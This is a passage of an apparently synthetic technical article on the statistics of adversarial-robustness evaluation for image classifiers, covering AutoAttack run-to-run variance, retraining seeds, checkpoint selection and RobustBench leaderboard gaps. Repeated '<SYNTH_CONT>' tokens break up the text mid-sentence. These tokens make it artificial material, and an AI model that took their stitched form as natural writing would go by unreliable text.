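| 5 | 60.33% | 60.20% | +0.13 |
| 20 | 60.01% | 60.20% | −0.19 |

After one attempt, A leads by 60 images. If 200 images are discordant, McNemar's test gives $z = 60/\sqrt{200} = 4.2$, which is highly significant. The test correctly shows that A was robust to this attack on more images, but B is more robust to a longer search.

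In Liu and colleagues' results, two pairs of neighbouring networks swapped places. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with geometry-aware reweighting led another by 59.64% to 59.53% under AutoAttack but trailed it by 59.18% to 59.38% under the new ensemble. On ImageNet, one network led another by 26.24% to 25.32% under AutoAttack but trailed it by 24.80% to 25.00% under the new ensemble. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the two CIFAR-10 networks in their original order.

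### Reversals after adding a component

Reversals are more likely if one network has a component that obstructs the attack. Four RobustBench entries consist of an existing robust network with such an addition. Three of them use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The fourth adds a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The table compares each one with the original network, using the CIFAR-10 table and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table:

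| Modified network | Lead over the original, AutoAttack (points) | Lead over the original, best-known (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first CIFAR-10 network | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 network | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 network | +2.11 | −0.41 |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | +4.70 | −2.36 |

All four additions seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but all four networks scored below the originals when the evaluation took the added component into account. For MeanSparse, the evaluators adapted how the attack computes gradients. For the neural ODE network, they included adversarial examples made against the original network, which has no ODE block to obstruct the search.

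A larger test set would not have exposed the error. The first MeanSparse network led the original by 157 images under AutoAttack. Even if 8% of the images had been discordant, $z$ would have been 5.6. A larger set would have made the apparent gain look even more certain.

### Unequal attack budgets

Rankings often reverse when networks are scored with different attacks. For 25 CIFAR-10 networks with the same perturbation limit, Croce and Hein list both the robust accuracy from the original paper and their own AutoAttack score. The two sets of scores disagree on the order of 96 of the 300 possible pairs. Eighty of these reversals involve five networks whose papers had overestimated their robustness by more than 20 points. Without those five, 16 of the remaining 190 pairs still change order. In one of these pairs, the reported scores were 47.18% and 46.19%, but the AutoAttack scores were 41.44%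 and 41.47%.

A comparison can hold even when the networks were attacked with unequal effort. In the pre-training study, the network that scored 52.9% after 1,000 restarts was still 7.1 points ahead of a normally trained baseline tested with a weaker attack. A stronger attack on the baseline could only have increased that lead, apart from the sampling error in the 1,000-image score. A lead is less secure if the leading network faced the weaker attack.

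On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the networks ranked 22nd and 23rd scored 62.79% and 62.80% under AutoAttack. The 23rd-ranked network was also tested with MultiTargeted, which lowered its score to 62.76% and put it behind the other. The leaderboard lists no such test for the 22nd-ranked network, so its three-image lead may exist only because it was tested with fewer attacks.

Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises papers in which a new attack outperforms older ones but the attacks had different numbers of forward and backward passes through the network. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that internal restarts and extra tuning favour attacks that use more computation. Their benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of passes. It also keeps the best perturbation found at any point, whereas some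 software returns only the last one and may lose an earlier success.

Cinà and colleagues evaluated 102 attacks on nine networks. They measured each attack's optimality, a score that reaches 100% if the attack matches the best result from all tested attacks at every perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library but only 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the loss function. Results in two papers may therefore come from attacks of very different strength, even if both papers name Auto-PGD as the attack.

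The number of iterations can also determine which attack is stronger. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares the ACG attack with a modified version, ReACG. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG gave lower robust accuracies than ACG with up to about 200 iterations, but higher ones with 400 or more. On ImageNet, ReACG was stronger at every number of iterations tested. An evaluator who chose between them after a short trial on CIFAR-10 would pick the weaker attack for a long run.

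Using the same attack and budget on two networks removes one source of bias, but it does not make their values of $m$ equal. The MeanSparse networks and their originals were all evaluated with the standard AutoAttack, and the comparison was still wrong by about two to three points.

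## Variation between repeated runs of the same evaluation

When AutoAttack is run twice with identical settings on 10,000 test images, the number of images still classified correctly usually differs by only a few. The difference is larger if the attack relies mainly on random search or if the classifier itself uses random numbers. Changing the software can also shift the score more than changing the random seed.

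### Where chance enters an AutoAttack run

Melis and colleagues list how each gradient attack draws its random starting point. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, APGD shifts every number in the image by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, it moves the image a distance of $\varepsilon$ in a random direction. FAB starts from the original image or from a random point within half the limit. Square Attack uses random numbers throughout, to choose the position and new values of every square.

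A generator produces all these numbers from a seed. A copy of the AutoAttack code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, takes the seed from the computer's clock if the user sets none, so two runs with default settings differ. Setting the seed makes a run easier to repeat, but its result is still only one of many that different seeds would give.

Most of this randomness does not affect the score, because AutoAttack makes up to 20 attempts on each image. If ten independent attempts each had a 50% chance of breaking an image, the image would survive all ten in only one of every 1,024 runs on average. The score can change between runs only because of images that AutoAttack breaks in some runs but not in others.

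### Four seeds on four networks

In 2021, Croce and colleagues repeated the full AutoAttack evaluation with four seeds on each of four RobustBench networks. They reported the average robust accuracy and its standard deviation. Each run's score is a whole number of images, so the printed standard deviation also reveals how far apart the highest and lowest runs were:

| Test set and limit | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Standard deviation (images) | Highest minus lowest run (images) |
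|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 62.82% | 0.016 | 1.6 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 78.80% | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 28.84% | 0.018 | 1.8 | 4 or 5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ (5,000 images) | 25.31% | 0.010 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the first network, the sampling error from the choice of images is 0.48 points, 30 times the standard deviation between runs. The binomial formula already covers both when generalising to new photographs, so there is no need to add them. Variation between runs matters separately only for claims about these particular 10,000 images.

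Seed variation can also decide the order of two networks with almost equal scores. If each network's total has a standard deviation of 1.6 images, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 2.3 images, and a gap of up to four images could easily come from the seeds. The leaderboard lists the first network in the table at 62.80% under AutoAttack, two images below its four-seed average. The neighbouring network on the leaderboard has 62.79%, so another pair of seeds could well have reversed the order of these two AutoAttack scores.

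A standard deviation from four runs is a rough estimate. If the totals are about normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured one, or from 0.009 to 0.060 points for the first network. The upper end is an eighth of the sampling error. The zero in the second row is also uncertain, because a single image with an even chance of breaking in each run would give four identical totals one time in eight.

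If the three CIFAR networks have the same true standard deviation, we can estimate it better by pooling their 12 runs. The pooled estimate is 0.014 points, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.025.

### How many images are borderline

The spread between runs sets a minimum for the number of borderline images, those that a complete run may or may not break. Let $k$ be their number and $q_i$ the probability that one run breaks image $i$. If the images break independently, the variance of the total is

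$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i(1-q_i) \le \frac{k}{4}$$

because $q(1-q)$ is never more than a quarter. A standard deviation of 1.6 images means a variance of about 2.6, so the first network must have at least ten borderline images. There are more if the probabilities are far from one half. The next table gives the number of images that would produce the same standard deviation if all had the same probability:

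| Probability that one run breaks the image | Borderline images | Survivors in an average run | Excess in the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 259 | 256 | 2.6 |

The last column shows how far the average score is above the score AutoAttack would reach if it were repeated indefinitely. A standard deviation of 0.016 points is equally consistent with a gap of 0.03 points and a gap of 2.6 points.

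A list of the images broken in each run would help show which row is closest to the truth. If most of the images that changed had broken in only one run out of four, their probability of breaking in any one run would be low, and many similar images would probably still be unbroken. Reporting the lowest of several totals makes little use of the repeated runs, since the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, or about two images here.

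### Random starts switched on and off

Melis and colleagues took a different approach and switched the random starting points off. They attacked three ordinary robust networks and one with obfuscated gradients, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They also switched expectation over transformation (EoT) on and off. This technique averages the gradient over several passes and is meant for classifiers that use random numbers. The table shows how the success rate of all four attacks together changed when they turned random starts on:

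| Network and limit | Without EoT | With EoT |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 32.2% to 32.2% | 32.2% to 32.3% |
| PreActResNet-18, $\ell_\infty$ | 41.4% to 41.4% | 41.5% to 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12, $\ell_\infty$ | 41.9% to 42.0% | 42.1% to 42.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, $\ell_2$ | 17.2% to 17.2% | 17.2% to 17.2% |
| PreActResNet-18, $\ell_2$ | 34.2% to 34.2% | 34.1% to 34.1% |
| XCiT-L12, $\ell_2$ | 28.5% to 28.5% | 28.4% to 28.4% |
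| k-winners-take-all, $\ell_\infty$ | 86.5% to 86.3% | 86.2% to 86.7% |

For the three ordinary networks, nine of the 12 comparisons show no change. In two of the others, random starts broke one more image, and in the third they broke one fewer. We would expect changes of this size from the four-seed test. If the variance is proportional to the number of images, a spread of 1.6 images in 10,000 corresponds to 0.5 images in 1,000.

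Each setting was run once, with one fixed seed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random starts from chance variation between seeds. Square Attack's proposals also remained random in every setting. Averaging identical gradients with EoT should have no effect on a network without randomness, yet turning EoT on changed the XCiT total under the $\ell_\infty$ limit by two images when random starts were off. Melis and colleagues' switch also altered the gradient at the start of the attack, and even such a small change in the computation seems to be enough to change the total by an image or two.

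The k-winners-take-all network was less stable, as one would expect from its misleading gradients. Without EoT, random starts raised the first attack's success rate from 64.3% to 65.6%, or by 13 images. After Square Attack, the last in the sequence, the total was two images lower with random starts than without them. With EoT, it was five images higher.

### Attacks that rely on random search

*Square Attack* (2019), which introduced AutoAttack's fourth attack, includes a test of that attack alone with ten seeds on 1,000 images. A robust network on MNIST had a robust accuracy of 87.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 16.0% under an $\ell_2$ limit, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

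The second figure is surprisingly high. If the images break independently and 160 of 1,000 survive on average, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.16 \times 0.84} = 11.6$ images, or 1.16 points. It reaches that value only if every image has the same 16% chance of surviving. An estimate from ten runs could overshoot by this much. Images in the same run may also have shared some random draws, which would make them tend to survive or break together. Either way, chance probably affected a large share of the images.

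*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports a similar spread for a newer attack that also uses only the classifier's scores. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 1.2 points for each of 11 networks and at most 0.3 points for their average. Averaging over networks greatly reduces the random variation, so the smaller figure does not indicate how precisely the attack measures a single network's accuracy.

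In the full AutoAttack sequence, Square Attack adds little run-to-run variation for most CIFAR-10 networks, because the gradient attacks have already broken nearly every image it could break. It has more influence on MNIST, where Croce and Hein found that it was the strongest single attack on almost every network they tested.

### Classifiers that use random numbers

Some defences add random noise to the image or to the network's internal signals. The classifier may then give two different answers to the same altered image, and the image can no longer be simply robust or broken. A natural replacement is the probability of a correct answer under the worst allowed perturbation:

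$$R = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\Pr\big[\text{the classifier labels } x_i+\delta \text{ correctly}\big]$$

Every image with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 adds to the variation between runs, even if the attack always finds the same perturbation. Croce and colleagues cite this change in the meaning of robust accuracy as one reason for excluding such classifiers from RobustBench.

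Croce and Hein measured the effect on several randomized CIFAR-10 classifiers. They made the adversarial images once and had each classifier label them five times. For the combined AutoAttack score, they used the version of each image that the classifier had got wrong most often. JEM in the table is a classifier that also models how likely each image is, tested in three versions:

| Classifier and limit | Images | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Sampling error (points) |
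|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ResNets, 8/255 | 10,000 | 45.56% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training, 8/255 | 1,000 | 26.3% | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| ME-Net without it, 8/255 | 1,000 | 18.2% | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| JEM, three versions, 8/255 | 10,000 | 6.36% to 9.92% | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| JEM, three versions, 4/255 | 10,000 | 42.55% to 47.97% | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

The ME-Net figures are the largest partly because Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images for this slow defence. On 10,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.85 points would shrink to about 0.27, a little above the ResNet ensemble's. Both defences still have far more borderline images than the ordinary networks. By the same inequality, at least 289 of the 1,000 images were borderline for ME-Net with adversarial training, and at least 1,600 of 10,000 for the ensemble. JEM varied less because its random component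 has little effect on its answers.

These standard deviations cover only the classifier's randomness. They leave out the variation that a new attack would add, because the adversarial images stayed the same.

Randomness can also bias the score. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces one such error to the way AutoAttack chooses its adversarial images. The original code accepts an altered image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. Suppose the classifier mislabels each candidate one time in ten. Over 100 iterations, it will almost certainly mislabel at least one, and the attack will save that image. When the evaluator runs the classifier on the saved image again, it will be correct nine times out of ten, although a longer search might have found a perturbation that fools it nearly every time.

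The paper's corrected version tests candidates 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered the measured robust accuracy of purification defences by up to 10 points.

For purification, the choice of attack again changes measured robust accuracy more than repeating the evaluation does. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports robust accuracies with spreads of 0.89 to 1.44 points. The DiffPure defence scored 74.38 ± 1.03% when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, but 46.84 ± 1.44% when it used an approximation called the surrogate process, so the first result was more than 27 points too high.

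*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) removes the randomness by using the same random numbers during the attack and the test. Robust accuracy then dropped to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on ImageNet. This protocol gives a repeatable score, but it measures robustness against an attacker who knows in advance which random numbers the defence will use, which a real attacker might not.

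### Software and preprocessing

A change in software can change a score even when no random numbers are involved. Clean ImageNet accuracy differed by up to eight images between the library versions that Croce and colleagues compared, while the standard deviation between AutoAttack runs on their ImageNet network was half an image. They noticed no such problem on the other test sets. They chose PyTorch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2 for the leaderboard and expected other versions to give the same overall ranking. That is plausible if every network is evaluated with the same software, since most of the shift should then cancel out, but a gap of a few images between networks tested with different versions would mean little.

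In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected the preprocessing for RobustBench's common-corruptions leaderboard, and the top two ImageNet entries changed places. This leaderboard measures accuracy on images degraded by effects such as fog or blur, without any attacker. The ImageNet pictures for this test are already 224 pixels wide and high, but the evaluation code enlarged them to 256 and then cut out the central 224, which discarded about 23% of each picture's area. The correction removed this unnecessary step. The test involves no random numbers, so repeating it with the old code would have given the same wrong order.

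Preprocessing errors in attack software can have larger effects. *Square Attack*, which compares its attack with an older one called Bandits, reports that the published Bandits code selected the correctly classified images without first standardizing them, although the networks had been trained on standardized images. After the correction, Bandits failed on 2.0% of images for one ImageNet network under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, compared with 8.4% in the original paper.

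Default settings also differ between libraries. Cinà and colleagues got poor results from the ART library's version of APGD, partly because of its number of random starts. According to *AttackBench*, ART uses five by default, while the original code and another library, AdvLib, use one. More starts would normally make an attack stronger, but the benchmark limits the total number of passes through the network, and the extra starts used up this allowance before the attack could try smaller perturbations. The original code and AdvLib also have different default loss functions, so nobody else can repeat a run if the evaluator reports only "APGD" and a seed.

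## Variation between retrained copies of the same method

A test on two checkpoints can show that one network is more robust than another, but not that its training method is better, because retraining both networks with new random seeds could change the order. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives an example from a related field, comparing RepNoise and BECON, two methods meant to make released models harder to misuse. With the first seed, RepNoise had a lower (better) harmful score than BECON, 15.74 versus 27.47. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed below 25.

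Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call a single trained network an artifact and the recipe that produced it a procedure. Someone choosing a network to deploy needs to compare artifacts, but research papers usually make claims about procedures. Supporting those claims requires training each method several times.

Training starts from random weights, presents the images in random order, and crops and flips them at random. Bouthillier and colleagues varied such sources of randomness one at a time on five tasks, with 200 runs each. The choice of data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and data order and automatic tuning of the training settings each caused about as much as initial weights. Researchers who change only the seed therefore measure only part of the variation.

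### Measured spreads in adversarial training

Most robust networks come from adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training images at every step. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, each trained new and established methods three times and ran AutoAttack on every network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* did the same for fast training methods. The table shows some of their comparisons, as mean robust accuracy ± standard deviation between runs. The last column is a 95% margin for the gain, calculated from these figures with Welch's t-test:

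| Study | Test set and network | Baseline | New method | Gain (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | 51.07 ± 0.11 | 51.25 ± 0.30 | 0.18 | ±0.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 53.51 ± 0.39 | 53.98 ± 0.23 | 0.47 | ±0.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 | 25.78 ± 0.23 | 27.53 ± 0.19 | 1.75 | ±0.5 |
| Ye and colleagues | ImageNet-100, WRN-28-4 | 43.21 ± 1.21 | 45.36 ± 0.57 | 2.15 | ±2.5 |
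| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.72 ± 0.22 | 47.94 ± 0.25 | 0.22 | ±0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 51.88 ± 0.18 | 52.10 ± 0.31 | 0.22 | ±0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.07 ± 0.12 | 22.12 ± 0.08 | 1.05 | ±0.2 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | CIFAR-10 at 4/255, WRN-28-10 | 61.58 ± 0.12 | 62.12 ± 0.42 | 0.54 | ±1.0 |

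The CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet test sets have 10,000 images each, and ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, has 5,000. Only two of the eight gains exceed their margins. Neither is on CIFAR-10, although all five CIFAR-10 gains are of a size that papers commonly report as progress. The ImageNet-100 gain of 2.15 points is the largest in the table, but the baseline varied so much between runs that the gain could be due to chance.

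Two older results and one with a different type of attack show similar spreads. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.13 points over five runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under PGD with 100 steps. The method's 2.3-point gain is far too large to be due to the seeds. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), five runs of ResNet-18 on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100 scored between 22.12% and 22.52% under PGD. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds, under a version of AutoAttack that changes only a few pixels.

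A standard deviation estimated from three training runs is even less certain than one from four attack runs, since the true value may be anywhere from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. For the ±0.11 in the first row, the true standard deviation could therefore be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.7 points.

### An example with three seeds per method

The second row of the table compares AWP, an established variant of adversarial training, with ExGrad, the new method. Each mean comes from three runs, so the standard error of the difference is

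$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39^2}{3}+\frac{0.23^2}{3}} = 0.26 \text{ points}$$

ExGrad's lead of 0.47 points over AWP is 1.8 standard errors. With only three runs per method, the standard deviations are too uncertain to use the normal multiplier of 1.96, so Welch's test uses 3.05. The resulting 95% interval is −0.33 to 1.27 points, and the p-value is about 0.16. Although ExGrad's mean is higher, the results are also consistent with a small advantage for AWP. If ten runs per method had given the same means and standard deviations, the margin of error would have been ±0.31 points and the lead would have been significant.

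Comparing the runs seed by seed does not necessarily help. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared ordinary accuracy this way with three seeds, and the mean difference of 0.10 points had an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. With three pairs the multiplier rises to 4.30, so pairing helps only if the same seeds tend to give both methods high or low accuracy.

### What more runs reduce, and what only more images reduce

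Suppose an evaluator trains $k$ copies by one method, tests them all on the same $n$ images and averages the scores. Let $p$ be the method's average robust accuracy, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the copies' true robust accuracies (those on an unlimited supply of images), and $d$ the discordant share for two copies. Apart from a negligible term, the variance of the mean is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{d}{2nk} + \frac{p(1-p)-d/2}{n}$$

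The first term comes from real differences between the copies, and only more runs reduce it. The second arises because each copy fails on a somewhat different set of images, and both more runs and more images reduce it. (If a share $r$ of copies is robust on an image, two copies disagree on it with probability $2r(1-r)$, which is twice the variance of one outcome.) The third comes from images that are easy or hard for every copy, and only more images reduce it. For $p$ = 50%, $d$ = 10% and $\sigma$ = 0.1 points, the standard errors are:

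| Training runs | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 points | 0.27 points |
| 3 | 0.47 points | 0.24 points |
| 10 | 0.45 points | 0.23 points |

Training ten copies instead of one improves the estimate far less than testing one copy on four times as many images. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) gives the general form of this result for repeated evaluations that share data. If each evaluation has variance $v$ and each pair has covariance $c$, the mean of $k$ evaluations has variance $v/k + (k-1)c/k$, which never falls below $c$.

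More runs matter much more when comparing two methods, because most of the third term cancels if both are tested on the same images. Let $d_{AB}$ be the discordant share for a copy of method A and a copy of method B. If both methods have the same $\sigma$ and $d$, and the lead is small, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{lead}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{d}{nk} + \frac{d_{AB}-d}{n}$$

The last term remains because some images suit one method better than the other. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that more runs do not reduce such an effect and that it does not show up in the spread between runs. The margins in the table of gains therefore apply only to the test images used. If $d_{AB}$ were 12% and $d$ were 10%, the standard error in the three-seed example would rise from 0.26 to 0.30 points for new images.

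### Whether retrained copies really differ

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained one network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and concluded that the seed alone could explain a difference of 0.5 points in ordinary accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of this variation is luck on the particular test images.

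Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test set into halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. If each network's errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation would be

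$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. This comes to 0.145 points, almost the whole observed spread. Jordan estimates that the accuracies on new images have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

The same explanation could account for most of the measured spreads in robust accuracy. If errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.2 points on 10,000 images requires two copies to disagree on 8% of the images, and 0.3 points requires 18%. Both figures are within the range that Schwinn and colleagues' data give for the average pair of different robust networks, 5% to 22%. The copies could therefore be equally robust on new images, even though their test scores differ. To check this, researchers would need to save the outcome for every image and every copy.

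However, seeds can matter. Jordan found real differences between copies after very short training, when fine-tuning a large language model, and on test images unlike the training images. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 copies of a small CIFAR-10 network with an average accuracy of only 48.7%. The standard deviation was 1.36 points, while independent errors could produce at most 0.5. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs of a language model was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. AWP's standard deviation of 1.21 points across three runs on ImageNet-100 also looks real. Independent errors on 5,000 images could produce at most 0.71, and even then three runs would show 1.21 or more only about one time in 20.

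The largest differences between copies are in certified accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST without adversarial training and tried to certify the first 100 test images for each. At one perturbation limit, the average certified accuracy was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Independent outcomes on 100 images could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the copies differed greatly in how much the verifier could prove about them. Copies that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six limits tested, and results on the two halves were sometimes only weakly related, so much of that spread could be due to chance on particular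 images.

Le and Cao note that the spread on MNIST exceeds the largest gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2 to 10 points. But the MNIST networks were not trained to be robust, so their spread is a poor estimate of the spread among robustly trained networks. The comparison shows that those papers should report results for several seeds, but it does not show that their gains are due to chance.

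### Choosing the best checkpoint

Researchers usually save a checkpoint after every pass through the training images and must choose which one to report, because the last is often not the best. Ye and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training fell markedly after the 100th of 200 passes, while AWP's fell much less. They therefore chose the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set and ran AutoAttack on it.

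Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set score inflates that score, because the highest score is partly due to luck on the test images. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest score would be 0.31 points above the average. Successive checkpoints share many errors, so the real effect is probably smaller. The effect mostly cancels when both methods in a comparison use the same selection rule, but a method whose score fluctuates more between checkpoints gains more.

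Eve and colleagues regard checkpoint selection as a legitimate part of a training method if it uses only training data. Researchers can set aside some training images, use them to pick the checkpoint, and then evaluate it on the test set once.

Reporting only the best of several seeds has the same effect. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of five copies scores on average 0.29 points above the mean. If Jordan's result holds for robust accuracy, almost none of that advantage would carry over to new images.

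### When there is only one checkpoint

The usual objection to retraining a model many times is that it takes too much computing, which is true of large robust image classifiers but not of small ones. Sellam and colleagues needed 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips for each of their 25 language models, and they observe that most published results in their field rest on a few released checkpoints because training takes so much computing. At the speeds that Ye and colleagues measured, training a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 takes between 2.5 and 4.2 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the method. Researchers who can train only one large network can therefore still retrain a small one many times.

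A single run of each method is weak evidence of which is better. In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues accepted a new method if it beat the existing one by a typical published margin in one run. This rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were meaningfully better.

A paired test on two checkpoints is valid for those two networks, and it can also support a claim about the methods if the margin allows for real differences between retrained copies. With one run per method, the variance of the lead is $2\sigma^2 + d_{AB}/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between copies and $d_{AB}/n$ is the ordinary paired variance. If 8% of 10,000 images are discordant, the paired margin is ±0.55 points. Adding a $\sigma$ of 0.25 points, borrowed from the spread of smaller networks, widens it to ±0.89. The wider margin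 is probably too cautious, because the measured spread includes chance variation from the test images, but a larger network might also vary more than a small one. With either margin, a lead of two points would be convincing and a lead of 0.3 points would not.

Researchers can avoid most of the computation when testing a component added after training, such as MeanSparse, by adding it to several released networks and comparing each with its original. Sellam and colleagues recommend this paired design for changes to an existing language model.

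Small gains are also evidence of an improvement if they are consistent across several settings. Wang and colleagues tested two new methods and four established ones on three test sets with two architectures each. In each of the six combinations, one of the two new methods had the highest AutoAttack score. If all six methods were equally good, this would happen about once in 729 times. The combinations are not fully independent, since each test set appears twice, and researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines. Still, the six results together are better evidence of an improvement than the 0.22-point gain on CIFAR-10 alone.

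## What leaderboards report and which ranks they can support

A leaderboard ranks single checkpoints by one number, and each checkpoint usually comes from one training run. In the CIFAR-10 table that RobustBench published in April 2026, half of the gaps between neighbouring entries are at most 0.26 points, or 26 of the 10,000 test images.

### What an entry contains

For each network, RobustBench lists the ordinary accuracy, the AutoAttack score and the best-known robust accuracy, all to two decimal places. It also lists the architecture, the paper's venue and whether the training used extra data. Another column marks entries whose AutoAttack score may be unreliable. Of the 99 entries, two are marked, 65 are not, and 32, mostly older networks, are listed as "Unknown". Neither MeanSparse network is marked, although the AutoAttack scores of both proved too high.

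The table gives no margins of error, and neither it nor the result files behind it list the images that each network classified correctly under attack. The example file in Croce and colleagues' software guide, which covers one network, gives one overall figure for ordinary accuracy (85.34%), one for accuracy under AutoAttack (53.42%), and the robust accuracy that the original paper reported, rounded to 58%.

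Anyone with a graphics processor can produce the missing per-image outcomes, because the guide links to 76 of the CIFAR-10 networks and to the attack code. AutoAttack returns the altered images, so an evaluator only has to run the network on them and save the results. Attacking a mid-sized network takes about 12 hours, so a paired comparison of two takes about a day. Reproducing a best-known score from a special attack takes more work. At one bit per image, the outcomes would fill 1.25 kilobytes per network, or about 124 kilobytes for the whole table, and readers could use that file to run a paired test on any two entries.

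Some of the leaderboard's notes matter more than the second decimal of a score. Seven entries have a note that they use a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of them is in 35th place with 59.64%, 11 images ahead of the next entry. Its accuracy falls from 89.36% without an attack to 59.64% at the limit, an average of 3.7 points for each 1/255. If the evaluators used the smaller limit for this entry, attacking it at 8/255 could lower its score by roughly a third of a point, three times its lead.

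### Gaps between neighbours on CIFAR-10

The 99 entries have 98 gaps between neighbours:

| Gap in best-known robust accuracy | Number of gaps |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 points | 19 |
| 0.06 to 0.49 points | 47 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 points | 16 |
| 1 point or more | 16 |

Each of the 19 smallest gaps is less than six images, so none can be significant under the exact McNemar test, whatever the per-image outcomes. Four of these gaps are exact ties, yet the table gives the tied networks different ranks. A May 2026 copy of the software guide lists the same scores for the networks it includes, but reverses the order in all three ties between robust CIFAR-10 networks.

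Eight gaps are significant no matter how the two models' outcomes overlap. Seven are in the bottom quarter of the table, where the scores are further apart. The eighth is the 1.51-point gap between second and third place.

Whether the remaining 71 gaps are significant depends on the number of discordant images. In the data from Schwinn and colleagues, the average for pairs of older robust networks is between 5% and 22% of the test set. If every neighbouring pair had 5% discordant images (or as close to that as its scores allow), 37 of the 98 gaps would be significant at the 5% level. With 8%, 28 would be significant, and with 22%, about 20. In each case, most neighbours could change places on a new set of images.

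Ranks 21 to 23 are an extreme case, with scores of 62.83%, 62.79% and 62.76%. Seven images separate the first from the last, and even that lead would be significant only if at most one discordant image favoured the lower-ranked network. A split of 8 to 1 has an exact p-value of 0.04, while a split of 9 to 2 has a p-value of 0.07.

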